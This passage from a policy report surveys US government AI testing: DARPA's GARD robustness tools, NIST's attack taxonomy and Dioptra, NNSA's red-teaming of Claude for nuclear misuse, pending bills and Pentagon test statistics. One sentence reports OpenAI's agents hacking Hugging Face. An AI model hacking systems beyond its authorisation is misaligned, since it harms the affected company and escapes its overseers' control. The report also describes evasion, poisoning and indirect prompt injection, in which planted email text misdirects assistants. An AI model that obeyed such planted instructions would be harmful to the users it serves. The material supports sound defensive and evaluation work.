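Here x′ is an altered version of the input x, f(x′) is the model's answer and y is the correct answer. A test with one attack, A, tries only one altered version of each input, A(x). It therefore measures

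R_A = P(f(A(x)) = y) ≥ R.

Such a test can expose a weak defence but can't prove that a defence is strong. In the example, the first attack showed only that robust accuracy was at most 70%. The adaptive attack lowered that upper bound to 15%.

GARD's researchers repeatedly saw defences fail. DARPA reported in 2021 that developers often expected a defence to stop a wide range of attacks, then found that even minor variations defeated it, but it gave no figures. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST reference work by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), describes how two researchers got past ten methods for detecting deceptive inputs and another team defeated 13 published defences. It does not attribute either result to GARD.

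Vassilev and colleagues consider three kinds of defence more resilient. In adversarial training, developers add deceptive examples with correct labels to the training data. In randomised smoothing, they run the model on many noisy copies of an input and take the most common answer, which can guarantee a minimum for R if the attacker's changes are small. In formal verification, they use logic to prove that no permitted change alters the answer. These methods reduce accuracy, require a lot of computation, or both, and formal verification does not yet scale to large models.

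In March 2025, after GARD had ended, the NIST work still described it as an open problem to resist deceptive inputs without losing accuracy. GARD's four public outputs help people test defences or learn how to test them, but none is the general defence that DARPA wanted.

### What NIST's taxonomy covers

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and how to defend against them. Researchers posted more than 11,000 papers on the subject online between 2021 and July 2024, and different communities use different terms. NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, gives them a common vocabulary.

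| Class of attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input to a finished model | Stickers on a stop sign |
| Poisoning | Corrupts the training data or the model itself | The hidden fault in the coding model |
| Privacy attack | Extracts information about the training data or the model | Finding out whether a person was in a medical study |
| Direct prompting | Words a request so as to get round the model's restrictions | A disguised request for harmful instructions |
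| Indirect prompt injection | Plants instructions in material the model will read | An email that misdirects an AI assistant |

NIST applies the first three classes to predictive systems, which sort or score things. For generative systems, which produce text or images, the main classes are poisoning and the two kinds of prompting. NIST also classifies attacks by what the attacker wants and knows. An attacker may want to make a system unusable, make it give wrong answers, extract private information or misuse its abilities. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how it works and can usually only send it inputs and see the answers.

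A seller who calls a model "robust" promises almost nothing. A buyer can check a more specific claim, such as that the model resists evasion by a black-box attacker, and can see that this claim does not cover poisoning. These terms do not make test results comparable, though. Vassilev and colleagues write that published results routinely rest on different assumptions and methods, and that the field lacks reliable benchmarks.

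### What Dioptra does

NIST's Dioptra is a platform for running and recording tests of AI models. The institute's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence built it because the number of possible tests grows quickly. Ten attacks, ten defences, five models and four datasets make 2,000 combinations. According to NIST's *Motivation*, Dioptra's modular design lets researchers swap any of these parts and keep track of what they did.

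Dioptra saves a snapshot of the materials used in each experiment so that another tester can repeat it. NIST's *Dioptra* lists intended users including developers testing their own models, buyers testing a model before they accept it, and auditors. A buyer could use Dioptra to rerun a seller's robustness test with an attack that the seller did not try.

*Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) described an early version of Dioptra. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media that open-source development began in 2022 and the software left its pre-release stage on 26 July 2024 (*NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*). The release helped NIST meet a requirement of President Biden's executive order on AI.

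### Did NIST take anything from GARD?

GARD researchers and NIST's cybersecurity staff studied the same attacks at about the same time, but that does not show that one group borrowed from the other, because both could read the same public research.

The taxonomy's acknowledgements list people who commented on the draft and colleagues at NIST and the American and British AI institutes, but no defence programme. The six authors came from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the British institute, none of which is among the five organisations that built GARD's shared tools, though an author could still have worked with one of GARD's other teams. The clearest link to a security agency's research is a short passage on TrojAI, which the authors credit to DARPA and NIST, although IARPA ran it.

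Dioptra's record is similar. NIST attributes the software to its own employees and contractors and mentions no defence funding. None of Dioptra's 15 credited authors is among the five credited with the two versions of Armory. Users can add existing Python packages to Dioptra, so they could run ART inside it, but NIST's project description credits neither ART nor Armory. That omission is weaker evidence than the author list, because developers often use a library without mentioning it in a project description.

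The public record therefore shows no transfer from GARD to NIST, though it does not rule one out. A transfer within NIST is easier to establish, because Dioptra's documentation takes its three categories of attack on predictive systems from NIST's taxonomy.

The Pentagon's use of GARD's work is much better documented. The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a set of testing tools from the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. One of them, HEART, adapts some of ART's methods for military test engineers and includes guides and a version for people who write little code. An Army contract for JATIC also helped pay for the new version of Armory. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, describes GARD's tools on its website.

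### Who maintains the tools?

| Tool | Maintainer | Latest recorded state |
|---|---|---|
| ART | A team led by IBM, under the Linux Foundation's AI body | Version 1.20.1, the newest listed in June 2026 |
| Original Armory | None; its developers replaced it | Last code change in January 2024 |
| Armory-library, the replacement | Two Six Technologies | Last recorded code change in July 2025 |
| AI 100-2 | NIST, with outside authors | March 2025 edition; NIST noted an error in June 2025 for later correction |
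| Dioptra | NIST | Version 1.1.0, with development continuing |

ART is maintained, but releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists three critical security flaws in one component of the tool, affecting versions up to 1.20.1. Each could let an attacker take control of the computer running the test. Organisations that test untrusted models are especially exposed.

### What makes a transition succeed?

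DARPA's funding for GARD was temporary, but testing software needs new attacks, support for new models and security fixes for as long as people use it. IBM supported ART before GARD began and continued to do so afterwards. Armory depended more on government contracts, and its developers stopped work on the original version when GARD ended. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* lists three code contributors to the replacement over a year, and 61 downloads in a month from the main Python software site. The download count excludes copies obtained elsewhere, perhaps including military ones, but it does not suggest wide public use.

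ART and both versions of Armory use the open-source MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the software under very light conditions. The Pentagon could therefore adapt ART without negotiating with IBM, and Two Six could rebuild Armory in public. The licence doesn't guarantee maintenance, however, and the original Armory no longer receives updates.

JATIC had a named recipient, test engineers, so its developers could choose the methods those engineers needed and make them work with the other tools. DARPA offered GARD's tools to the research community in general, so NIST could use them, but nobody there was responsible for adopting them. IARPA avoided this problem in TrojAI by giving NIST a task from the start.

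GARD's general tools were suitable for publication, and Draper said a related programme would deal more specifically with the military. Even software adapted for the Pentagon can be public, as HEART is. The details of a weapon's sensors, or of an attack that defeated them, are much harder to release. Civilian testers may therefore get the software without learning which attacks worked in the military's tests.

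GARD began when the best-known attacks on AI involved altered images. Armory-library still specialises in evasion attacks, mainly on systems that classify images or detect objects. Version 1.20.0 of ART, released in 2025, added support for newer object detectors, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. Attention has meanwhile moved to language models and agents, but Armory's tests can't simply be applied to them.

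A tester can limit an attacker to small changes in a picture's brightness and colour, which gives "every permitted x′" a precise meaning. Text has no equally good measure, because adding one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Limiting the attacker to small changes also makes little sense when an agent reads web pages and emails that the attacker may have written entirely. The system receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, so text that it should only read can redirect it.

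The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy covers these attacks at length. It lists public tests for language models, including AgentDojo, which measures how easily planted instructions can hijack an agent. None of the listed tests comes from GARD.

GARD's main lesson about testing does apply to language models. A model that refuses a published list of harmful requests may fail when someone tailors them to it, just as compressing the road signs failed against an attacker who knew about it. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers can do with more time, resources or luck. Since existing defences offer incomplete protection, they suggest that developers assume an attacker will sometimes succeed and limit what the system can do when one does. For example, a developer could let an assistant read incoming email but require a person to approve any payment.

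AI Forge's robustness challenges cover agents as well as image systems, but its published process does not name an organisation to maintain the results.

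## What do the Energy Department's laboratories contribute?

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories matter most to AI safety because they employ people who can tell whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is correct. They are also permanent institutions, so they could maintain a testing tool long after a DARPA programme had ended, but AI Forge excludes them.

### What the laboratories have that NIST lacks

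The laboratories are much larger than CAISI. According to the sponsors of a 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress, they have 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the department, maintains the country's nuclear weapons and simulates them on classified computers. It has also authorised its first cloud service for secret nuclear data, built with Amazon Web Services, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*.

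The Energy Department also has legal authority over who may see "restricted data", an authority that NIST could not acquire by hiring more people. The Atomic Energy Act defines this category by subject, covering the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of their materials. The government has long held that it includes ideas that private people work out for themselves. On that reading, a language model could produce restricted data from public physics alone.

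The laboratories also employ biologists and chemists, but the laboratories are easier to replace in these fields than in nuclear work. Biology has no equivalent of restricted data, and much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers, so CAISI can write many of its own tests.

### Why a nuclear test needs a secret answer key

Scale AI could write the DualChem questions by hiring chemists. If CAISI did the same for nuclear weapons and a model confidently answered 100 questions, most evaluators could not tell which answers were right. They would need to know, because a right answer may be a secret, while a wrong one may only waste a weapon-builder's time.

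NNSA's experts can mark the answers, but their marks are sensitive. If NNSA told the developer which 30 of the 100 answers were correct, the developer would have a list of 30 true statements about nuclear weapons. The questions are also sensitive, because they show what the government thinks a weapon-builder needs to know. NNSA therefore has to run the test on a secure computer and tell the developer much less than it learned. This makes the fault harder to fix, because the developer's engineers can't see the answers they are supposed to prevent.

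### NNSA's work with Anthropic

In April 2024, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began to assess whether Anthropic's Claude models could help someone acquire nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent about a year "red teaming" the models in a secure environment, attacking them as a determined misuser would. NNSA then wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it.

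Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or benign. Because Anthropic could not share its users' conversations and NNSA could not share its secrets, they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

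The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. These three figures also reveal the make-up of the test. If *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful, the only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed, so

0.052 × *h* = 1 − 0.962, which gives *h* ≈ 0.73.

Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were therefore harmful, whereas harmful requests are presumably a tiny share of real questions about nuclear subjects. A test of 300 prompts would have included only about 80 benign ones. By the same reasoning as for rare failures in AI Forge, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 4% even with no false alarms among those 80.

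Even a much lower false-positive rate would be a problem in real use. Suppose people hold 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects and 100 of them are harmful. The classifier would catch about 95 of those. If it also flagged 1% of the benign conversations, it would add 999 false alarms, and fewer than one in ten flagged conversations would be harmful.

Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic and found false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that only discussed the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running. This was a fairer test than the invented prompts, although red team members may not write like real attackers.

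The evaluation was also weaker than TrojAI's because Anthropic built the test prompts from NNSA's examples, improved the classifier after each round of feedback, and does not report a final score on prompts it had never used. NNSA did check the labels, which makes the result more credible than a company's assessment of itself.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, calls the effort security theatre. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Her argument overlooks help that doesn't depend on secrets, such as gathering scattered public facts and explaining them to a novice. But she does identify a gap in the evidence, because the published figures measure how well the classifier sorts conversations, not what Claude could have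 told a weapon-builder without it. NNSA's red team is best placed to know that, but Anthropic's account does not include the team's findings.

### Other developers, and CAISI

Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. The Energy Department and ten of its laboratories also joined CAISI's TRAINS taskforce, which works across companies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists nuclear and radiological security among the subjects for joint tests but gives no results, so the Anthropic classifier is the only nuclear case here with published numbers.

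The arrangement was also voluntary, and politics could disrupt it. In early 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology, but did not say what would happen to the nuclear tests (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). By June the White House had led a thaw in relations, though a new dispute had meanwhile taken Anthropic's models offline (Axios, 2026, *They screwed us*). A dispute about military use could therefore have ended the government's access to a model it wanted to test for an unrelated danger.

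### Evaluation, research and computing

The laboratories can run classified evaluations, study AI safety in general and supply computing. The evidence for these roles is very uneven.

| Role | Examples | How much concerns AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Classified evaluation | NNSA's red teaming of Claude; the ten laboratories in TRAINS | All of it, though few results are public |
| General safety research | Lawrence Livermore's Mjölnir testbed; the security part of Idaho's Prometheus project | Security of AI in the energy industry, little on alignment |
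| Computing | The department's supercomputers; NNSA's classified cloud | Mostly science and weapons work |

Mjölnir, a testing platform that the department and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory introduced in April 2026, is the clearest example of the laboratories' research. A utility uploads an AI model that it wants to use in running the electricity grid, and the platform attacks the model. According to *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* (Edwards, 2026), Mjölnir measures how likely the model is to act unsafely, expose private data or perform worse when part of the system fails. Users can then compare models on these measures.

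Mjölnir and NIST's Dioptra do similar jobs. A laboratory that knows the grid may choose more realistic attacks, and NIST could learn from those attacks if it exchanged test methods with the laboratory. Mjölnir is less useful for models that no utility would run on its own equipment, and it does not look for the causes of unintended goals.

Prometheus is a project to design, license and build nuclear reactors faster with AI. Idaho National Laboratory leads it, with Oak Ridge, Argonne and Sandia. The department selected it to receive $60 million over three years, if Congress provides the money. HiddenLayer (2026), a security company, says it will help protect the project's AI systems from attack, but it has a product to sell and does not say how much of the $60 million is for security.

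Neither project comes close to addressing the alignment questions that no agency is responsible for. The laboratories may do such work in secret or as part of broader computer science research, but these two projects are not evidence of it.

Computing is a smaller advantage for the laboratories than it used to be. Brandon Williams, who heads NNSA, told an industry audience that his agency had been the leading customer for high-performance computing for 30 years, but that companies now far outspend the government on AI. "The U.S. government can no longer set the pace", he said. A frontier developer can test its own model without a laboratory's computers, but it may need a computer on which cleared staff can ask the model secret questions, and few organisations have one. NNSA said its classified cloud would support the Genesis Mission and didn't present it as a way to test commercial models,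 but it could suit both.

### How much of the Genesis Mission concerns safety?

Genesis, by far the department's largest AI effort, is meant to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. In March 2026 the department offered $293 million for teams to apply AI to 26 scientific and technical challenges, and in July it chose 278 projects involving 342 institutions, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). That month the administration announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments from over 15 agencies, in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Partners added more than $800 million in support, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026).

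The federal sum is about 500 times CAISI's allocation for 2026, though the two may not cover the same period. Very little of what Genesis has announced concerns AI safety. The safety work that counts towards the mission includes Mjölnir and HiddenLayer's part of Prometheus. A more typical product is Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that NNSA designed using AI and 3D printing to get from design to flight much faster and at lower cost (NNSA, 2026).

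NIST joined through an agreement with the department's Office of Science that it announced on 4 August 2026. It will contribute two projects with MITRE, a non-profit that operates research centres for the government. One will use AI to increase drone production tenfold in two years. The other will build AI agents that detect cyberattacks on power grids, water systems and hospitals, and repair the damage. This second project is meant to protect people from cyberattacks rather than from AI, although NIST will have to find out whether the agents are reliable enough to work on a power grid.

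NIST put $20 million into the two centres, twice CAISI's allocation for the year. *NIST Centers Focus on AI and Cybersecurity for Manufacturing* lists reducing "risks from reliance on insecure AI" as one of the centres' founding aims. That aim is the closest the agreement comes to safety, because NIST's announcement does not mention research on the safety of AI models. The agreement could make later cooperation on testing easier, since the two agencies are discussing other subjects, but it does not require such cooperation.

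### A bill to put evaluation in the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want the department to do much more. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would give it 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for every system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

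Developers would have to take part and hand over a model's code, training data and weights on request, whereas CAISI can only ask for them. A developer that refused could not release the model and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. The department would run classified tests, let red teams attack the models and report the results to the developer. Within 360 days, it would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

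The bill makes a model's release depend on the developer taking part and supplying information, but it sets no score that the model must reach. A developer that cooperated fully could therefore release a model that had done badly. This is close to the compromise in which Congress requires testing without giving the tester power over releases. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) makes the bill sound stricter than it is, describing it as barring a model from the market until it meets safety criteria.

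Congress has made little progress on the bill. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025), an unofficial tracker, still listed no later action in June 2026. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the sponsors asked congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and Trump dismissed the fears behind the proposals as a hoax.

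### Is the Energy Department the right home?

Secrecy is the first argument for putting the main programme in the Energy Department. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has to assess models' answers about nuclear weapons wherever Congress puts the programme, and a developer would rather give its weights to one secure laboratory than to two. The laboratories also have long experience of assessing systems they cannot fully test. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so NNSA uses simulations and experiments on weapon parts to decide whether the stockpile still works. That experience may only partly apply to AI, because nobody has equations for a language model comparable to those physicists have for a warhead.

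Part of the bill's appeal is the power to demand model weights, but that power would help any tester, and Congress could give it to CAISI. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would put AI oversight in the Commerce Department instead. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary could license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

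The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also covers subjects on which weapons laboratories have no special knowledge. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes significant damage to civil liberties, competition and labour markets. Its definition of loss of control covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would include many ordinary software faults. The department would need economists, lawyers and software testers as well as physicists, and it would repeat much of what CAISI already does.

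Classified testing would also limit who benefits. The bill provides for reports to developers and Congress but does not require the department to publish anything, so a hospital choosing a model might learn nothing from the tests.

Finally, the department has a conflict of interest, because it promotes AI through Genesis and would have to test models from Google and Microsoft, which are among its partners in the mission. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because of a similar conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it. The Energy Department descends from the half that did the promoting. Moving the programme to NIST would not remove the conflict, because CAISI also works to spread American AI.

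These objections are much weaker against a programme limited to nuclear risks. In July 2026 Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, proposed such a programme in the ATOMIC Act. The laboratories would test whether advanced models generate restricted data, help someone obtain a weapon or behave deceptively around nuclear systems. Covered developers would have to provide access, so the tests would no longer depend on a company's relations with the White House. According to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would apply only to developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years.

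The investment threshold could leave a gap in testing. Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio told Deseret News (2026) that testing the largest developers would in effect test smaller ones, because many of them train their models on the large models' answers. A smaller model trained this way may well acquire a large model's knowledge, but it won't necessarily have the refusals or the classifier that keep users from getting dangerous information out of the large one. If the smaller model's developer publishes the weights, NNSA could test it without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

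## How far can military and civilian AI testing share methods?

Military testers usually judge a whole system, including its operators, on one kind of mission, while CAISI judges a general model on many kinds of task. They can share statistics, test designs and software, but a good result from one often doesn't show what the other needs to know.

### How the Pentagon tests a system

Suppose the Army wants a small drone with an AI model that finds hidden vehicles in the drone's video. Developmental testing comes first, while the design can still change. Engineers check whether the parts meet their specifications, such as whether the model finds 90% of vehicles from a certain height. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers fly the drone in realistic conditions, and testers see whether they complete the mission. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023)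 lists maintainers, training and the help desk among the things testers may include in the cybersecurity part of an operational test.

Several offices share responsibility for testing an AI system. The table draws mainly on the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which covers operational tests of AI and took effect on 9 December 2024.

| Office | Part in testing |
|---|---|
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Approves developmental test strategies for certain major programmes and advises on others |
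| The services' operational test agencies | Plan and run operational tests |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | Reviews test plans for programmes on its oversight list and judges whether the testing was adequate |
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) | Writes guidance on testing AI and coordinates common tools |
| Milestone decision authority | Decides whether a programme may proceed |

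The testers inform the decision to buy, but the milestone decision authority makes it.

The manual's rules on data resemble NIST's practice. Developers train a model on one set of data and tune it on a second. They share a third set with the testers so that both sides measure the model in the same way. The testers keep a fourth set private, and it must include conditions absent from training. Military testers can obtain the training data and the model's weights by contract, whereas CAISI depends on the developer's goodwill.

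As issued, the manual does not apply to generative AI. It concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples, and the Pentagon planned to extend it once test procedures for other kinds had matured. Meanwhile, the CDAO launched GenAI.mil, which offers generative AI tools to all military, civilian and contract staff. The tools are cleared to handle controlled unclassified information, but that clearance concerns data protection, not the accuracy of their answers. Most of CAISI's experience is with generative models, so the Pentagon could probably learn more from it about these tools than about drones.

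### Fewer testers at headquarters

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to give the defence secretary independent advice on tests. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He said an internal review had found redundant work and that the change would save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found the office had 126 civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled. A defence official told DefenseScoop there were 82 civilians. The order therefore cut the civilian staff by between 63% and 72%.

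The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so not all of the fall reflects less scrutiny. But in February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on the Pentagon's "middle tier" fast track, according to Defense News' article of the same title.

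The remaining staff told GAO that they had been assigned programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The staff have an interest in saying so, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also concludes that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of oversight. Expertise had become scarce in fields including electronic warfare, which includes jamming a drone's radio link.

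The cuts matter more for AI because the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is now responsible for both speeding up AI adoption and overseeing developmental testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) explains that the Pentagon moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary in August 2025. DOT&E is outside that chain of command, so it has less reason to favour a quick result.

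### What Congress asked for

Section 1533 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, enacted on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop one framework for assessing its AI models. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) reproduces the text. The Pentagon had to set up a team, led by the head of the CDAO, by 1 June 2026. The team must finish the framework by 1 June 2027, and the Pentagon must use it to assess every "major" AI system by 1 January 2028.

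The definition of "major" fits office software better than weapons. Among other conditions, at least 500 people in the department must use the system each year. A chatbot for staff officers would easily qualify, while a drone model used by a few dozen soldiers might not, even if its mistakes were serious. Congress also did not name DOT&E to the team, although the secretary may add members.

The framework must include procedures for using assessments by agencies outside the Pentagon. This provides a legal basis for using CAISI's results in military decisions, but the team will decide how much weight to give them. Lawfare warns that the framework may emphasize safety less than the statute suggests, because Hegseth has also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" to target anything that slows AI down.

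### Why a good score may not predict success in the field

A test has construct validity if it measures what its users want to know. A test can be fair and give consistent results without having construct validity. For example, a model's score on archived photographs may not predict whether it will help soldiers find vehicles. The photographs may leave out dust and camouflage. If most of the pictures with vehicles also show a road, the model may score well by looking for roads instead of vehicles.

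Operators' responses to two models can reverse which one performs better. Suppose model A flags 90 of 100 hidden vehicles and model B flags 80. A also raises so many false alarms that soldiers distrust it and dismiss a third of its correct warnings, so they find 60 vehicles. They trust B and dismiss only one in 20 of its correct warnings, so they find 76. A benchmark that tested only the models would favour A. The Pentagon's manual requires testers to examine whether users can predict, interpret and respond to what the system does.

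The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, also cautioned that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its operational performance (CNAS (2025)). One of AI Forge's challenges is to develop evaluations that predict operational performance.

Military testers know the mission and can recruit the soldiers who will carry it out. CAISI can't copy this approach because it has no single mission to imitate. Hospitals, banks and programmers will use the models it tests in thousands of ways. The military can still use CAISI's general tests for screening. For example, if a model can't count the vehicles in a clear photograph, the Army doesn't need to send it to a test range.

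### A calculation that both can use

Both kinds of tester need to know how many successful trials justify a claim about reliability. The reasoning is the same as for AI Forge's rare failures, with *r*, the probability of success on one trial, in place of 1 − *p*. To claim a reliability of at least *r* with 95% confidence, testers need *n* independent successes and no failures, where

*r*^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *r*.

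For a reliability of 95%, 59 trials are needed. The probability that a 95% reliable system passes every trial is about 0.051 with 58 trials (0.95^58), which is just too high, and about 0.048 with 59. The last column of the table assumes that a test unit can fly two drone missions a day.

| Reliability to be shown | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at two missions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 15 days |
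| 95% | 59 | 30 days |
| 99% | 299 | 5 months |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4 years |

A single failure makes the test longer. If the testers plan to allow one, they need 93 trials to support the 95% claim.

CAISI could ask a language model 2,995 questions far more quickly than the Army could fly that many drone missions, so it can support much stronger claims about the model's answers than the Army can about the drone. But the questions have to differ enough to count as independent. Asking one question 2,995 times mainly shows how the model handles that question, just as 59 flights over the same field on one afternoon mainly show how the drone performs in those conditions.

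The trials must also resemble how people will use the system. Suppose all 59 flights were by day, but the unit will fly 30% of its missions at night. The trials support a reliability of 95% by day and provide no evidence about the night. If the drone always failed in the dark, its overall reliability could be as low as 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 67%. Even 2,995 successful daytime flights would raise this minimum only to about 70%. The testers would learn much more from a few flights at night.

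The claim also applies only to the version that the testers flew. The Air Force had this problem with the T-7A trainer aircraft. Boeing had flown hundreds of hours in prototypes, but the design then changed so much that testers could not use those hours to judge the aircraft's effectiveness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *test and evaluation*. AI models change more easily than aircraft. The Pentagon's manual warns that training a model twice on the same data can produce two different models, and it requires programmes to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after the system enters service.

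If a developer updated the drone's model every month, a 30-day test would end at about the time the tested version was replaced. Testers could rerun an automated set of pictures after each update and repeat flights only where the results changed. This would catch many new faults with fewer flights. But the 95% claim would still be supported only if results on the pictures predicted success in the field, which is again the problem of construct validity.

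An enemy will also look for conditions that the trials left out. A drone that succeeds on 59 flights may fail on the 60th because the enemy has painted a pattern on a tank.

### SABER

DARPA created its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to find out how well attacks on AI work outside a laboratory. Researchers have known since at least 2014 that they can manipulate AI by controlling its input. But they mostly demonstrated this with complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). An enemy in the field may have neither. The laboratory results could exaggerate the danger, or understate it if an enemy combines methods that researchers have tried only separately.

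*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) proposes a red team that may combine physical tricks such as decoys with attacks on the AI model, computer intrusion and electronic warfare. Bastian planned two nine-month exercises. In the first, the team would try to slow a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the second, to make an autonomous drone fail on scouting or strike missions. The two systems differ in viewpoint, lighting, sensors and freedom of movement, so an attack method that works on both is more likely to work on a third.

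The programme's measure of the red team's effectiveness is

1 / (*w*₁*P* + *w*₂*T* + *w*₃*C*),

where *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack on a normalised scale, and the three weights add up to one. The final goal for each exercise is a score 40% above the first experiment's.

In an invented case with equal weights, an attack halves the vehicle's speed from 20 to 10 km/h, so *P* = 0.5. If *T* = 0.4 and *C* = 0.3, the average is 0.4 and the team scores 2.5. If the team then produces the same attack in half the time at half the cost, it scores about 3.5 and meets the 40% goal, although the vehicle goes no slower. To raise the score as much through damage alone, the team would have to slow the vehicle to about 3 km/h. Including cost makes sense because an enemy can use a cheap attack more often,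 but a commander who saw only the score could not tell whether the attacks had become more harmful or just quicker and cheaper to produce.

DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million for SABER, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February. GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists another award of $4.7 million, dated 1 February. The two awards together nearly equal CAISI's allocation for the year. If the 24-month programme started in February, it will end in early 2028. SABER covers AI that recognises things rather than generative AI, so its attacks will not carry over directly to the models CAISI tests.

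### Shared tools and contact with NIST

The Pentagon's software is easier to share. JATIC, the CDAO's set of test tools, includes programs for routine jobs that any AI tester has to do. According to the CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), one splits data into training and test sets without favouring any subgroup, and another looks for wrong labels in the data. The CDAO also designed RAVEN, a ready-made platform, for organisations with no testing infrastructure. The CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* offers separate guidance on testing models, whole systems, the people who use them and military operations. A civilian agency could use most of the guidance on the first three.

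Pentagon testers presented JATIC at a Federal Aviation Administration summit in August 2022, in CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022). Less exchange with NIST is documented. DARPA uses NIST's definition of a red team for SABER, the Defense Department belongs to CAISI's TRAINS taskforce, and CAISI helped frame AI Forge's challenges. These contacts show that the defense agencies and NIST communicate, but not that either has adopted the other's tests.

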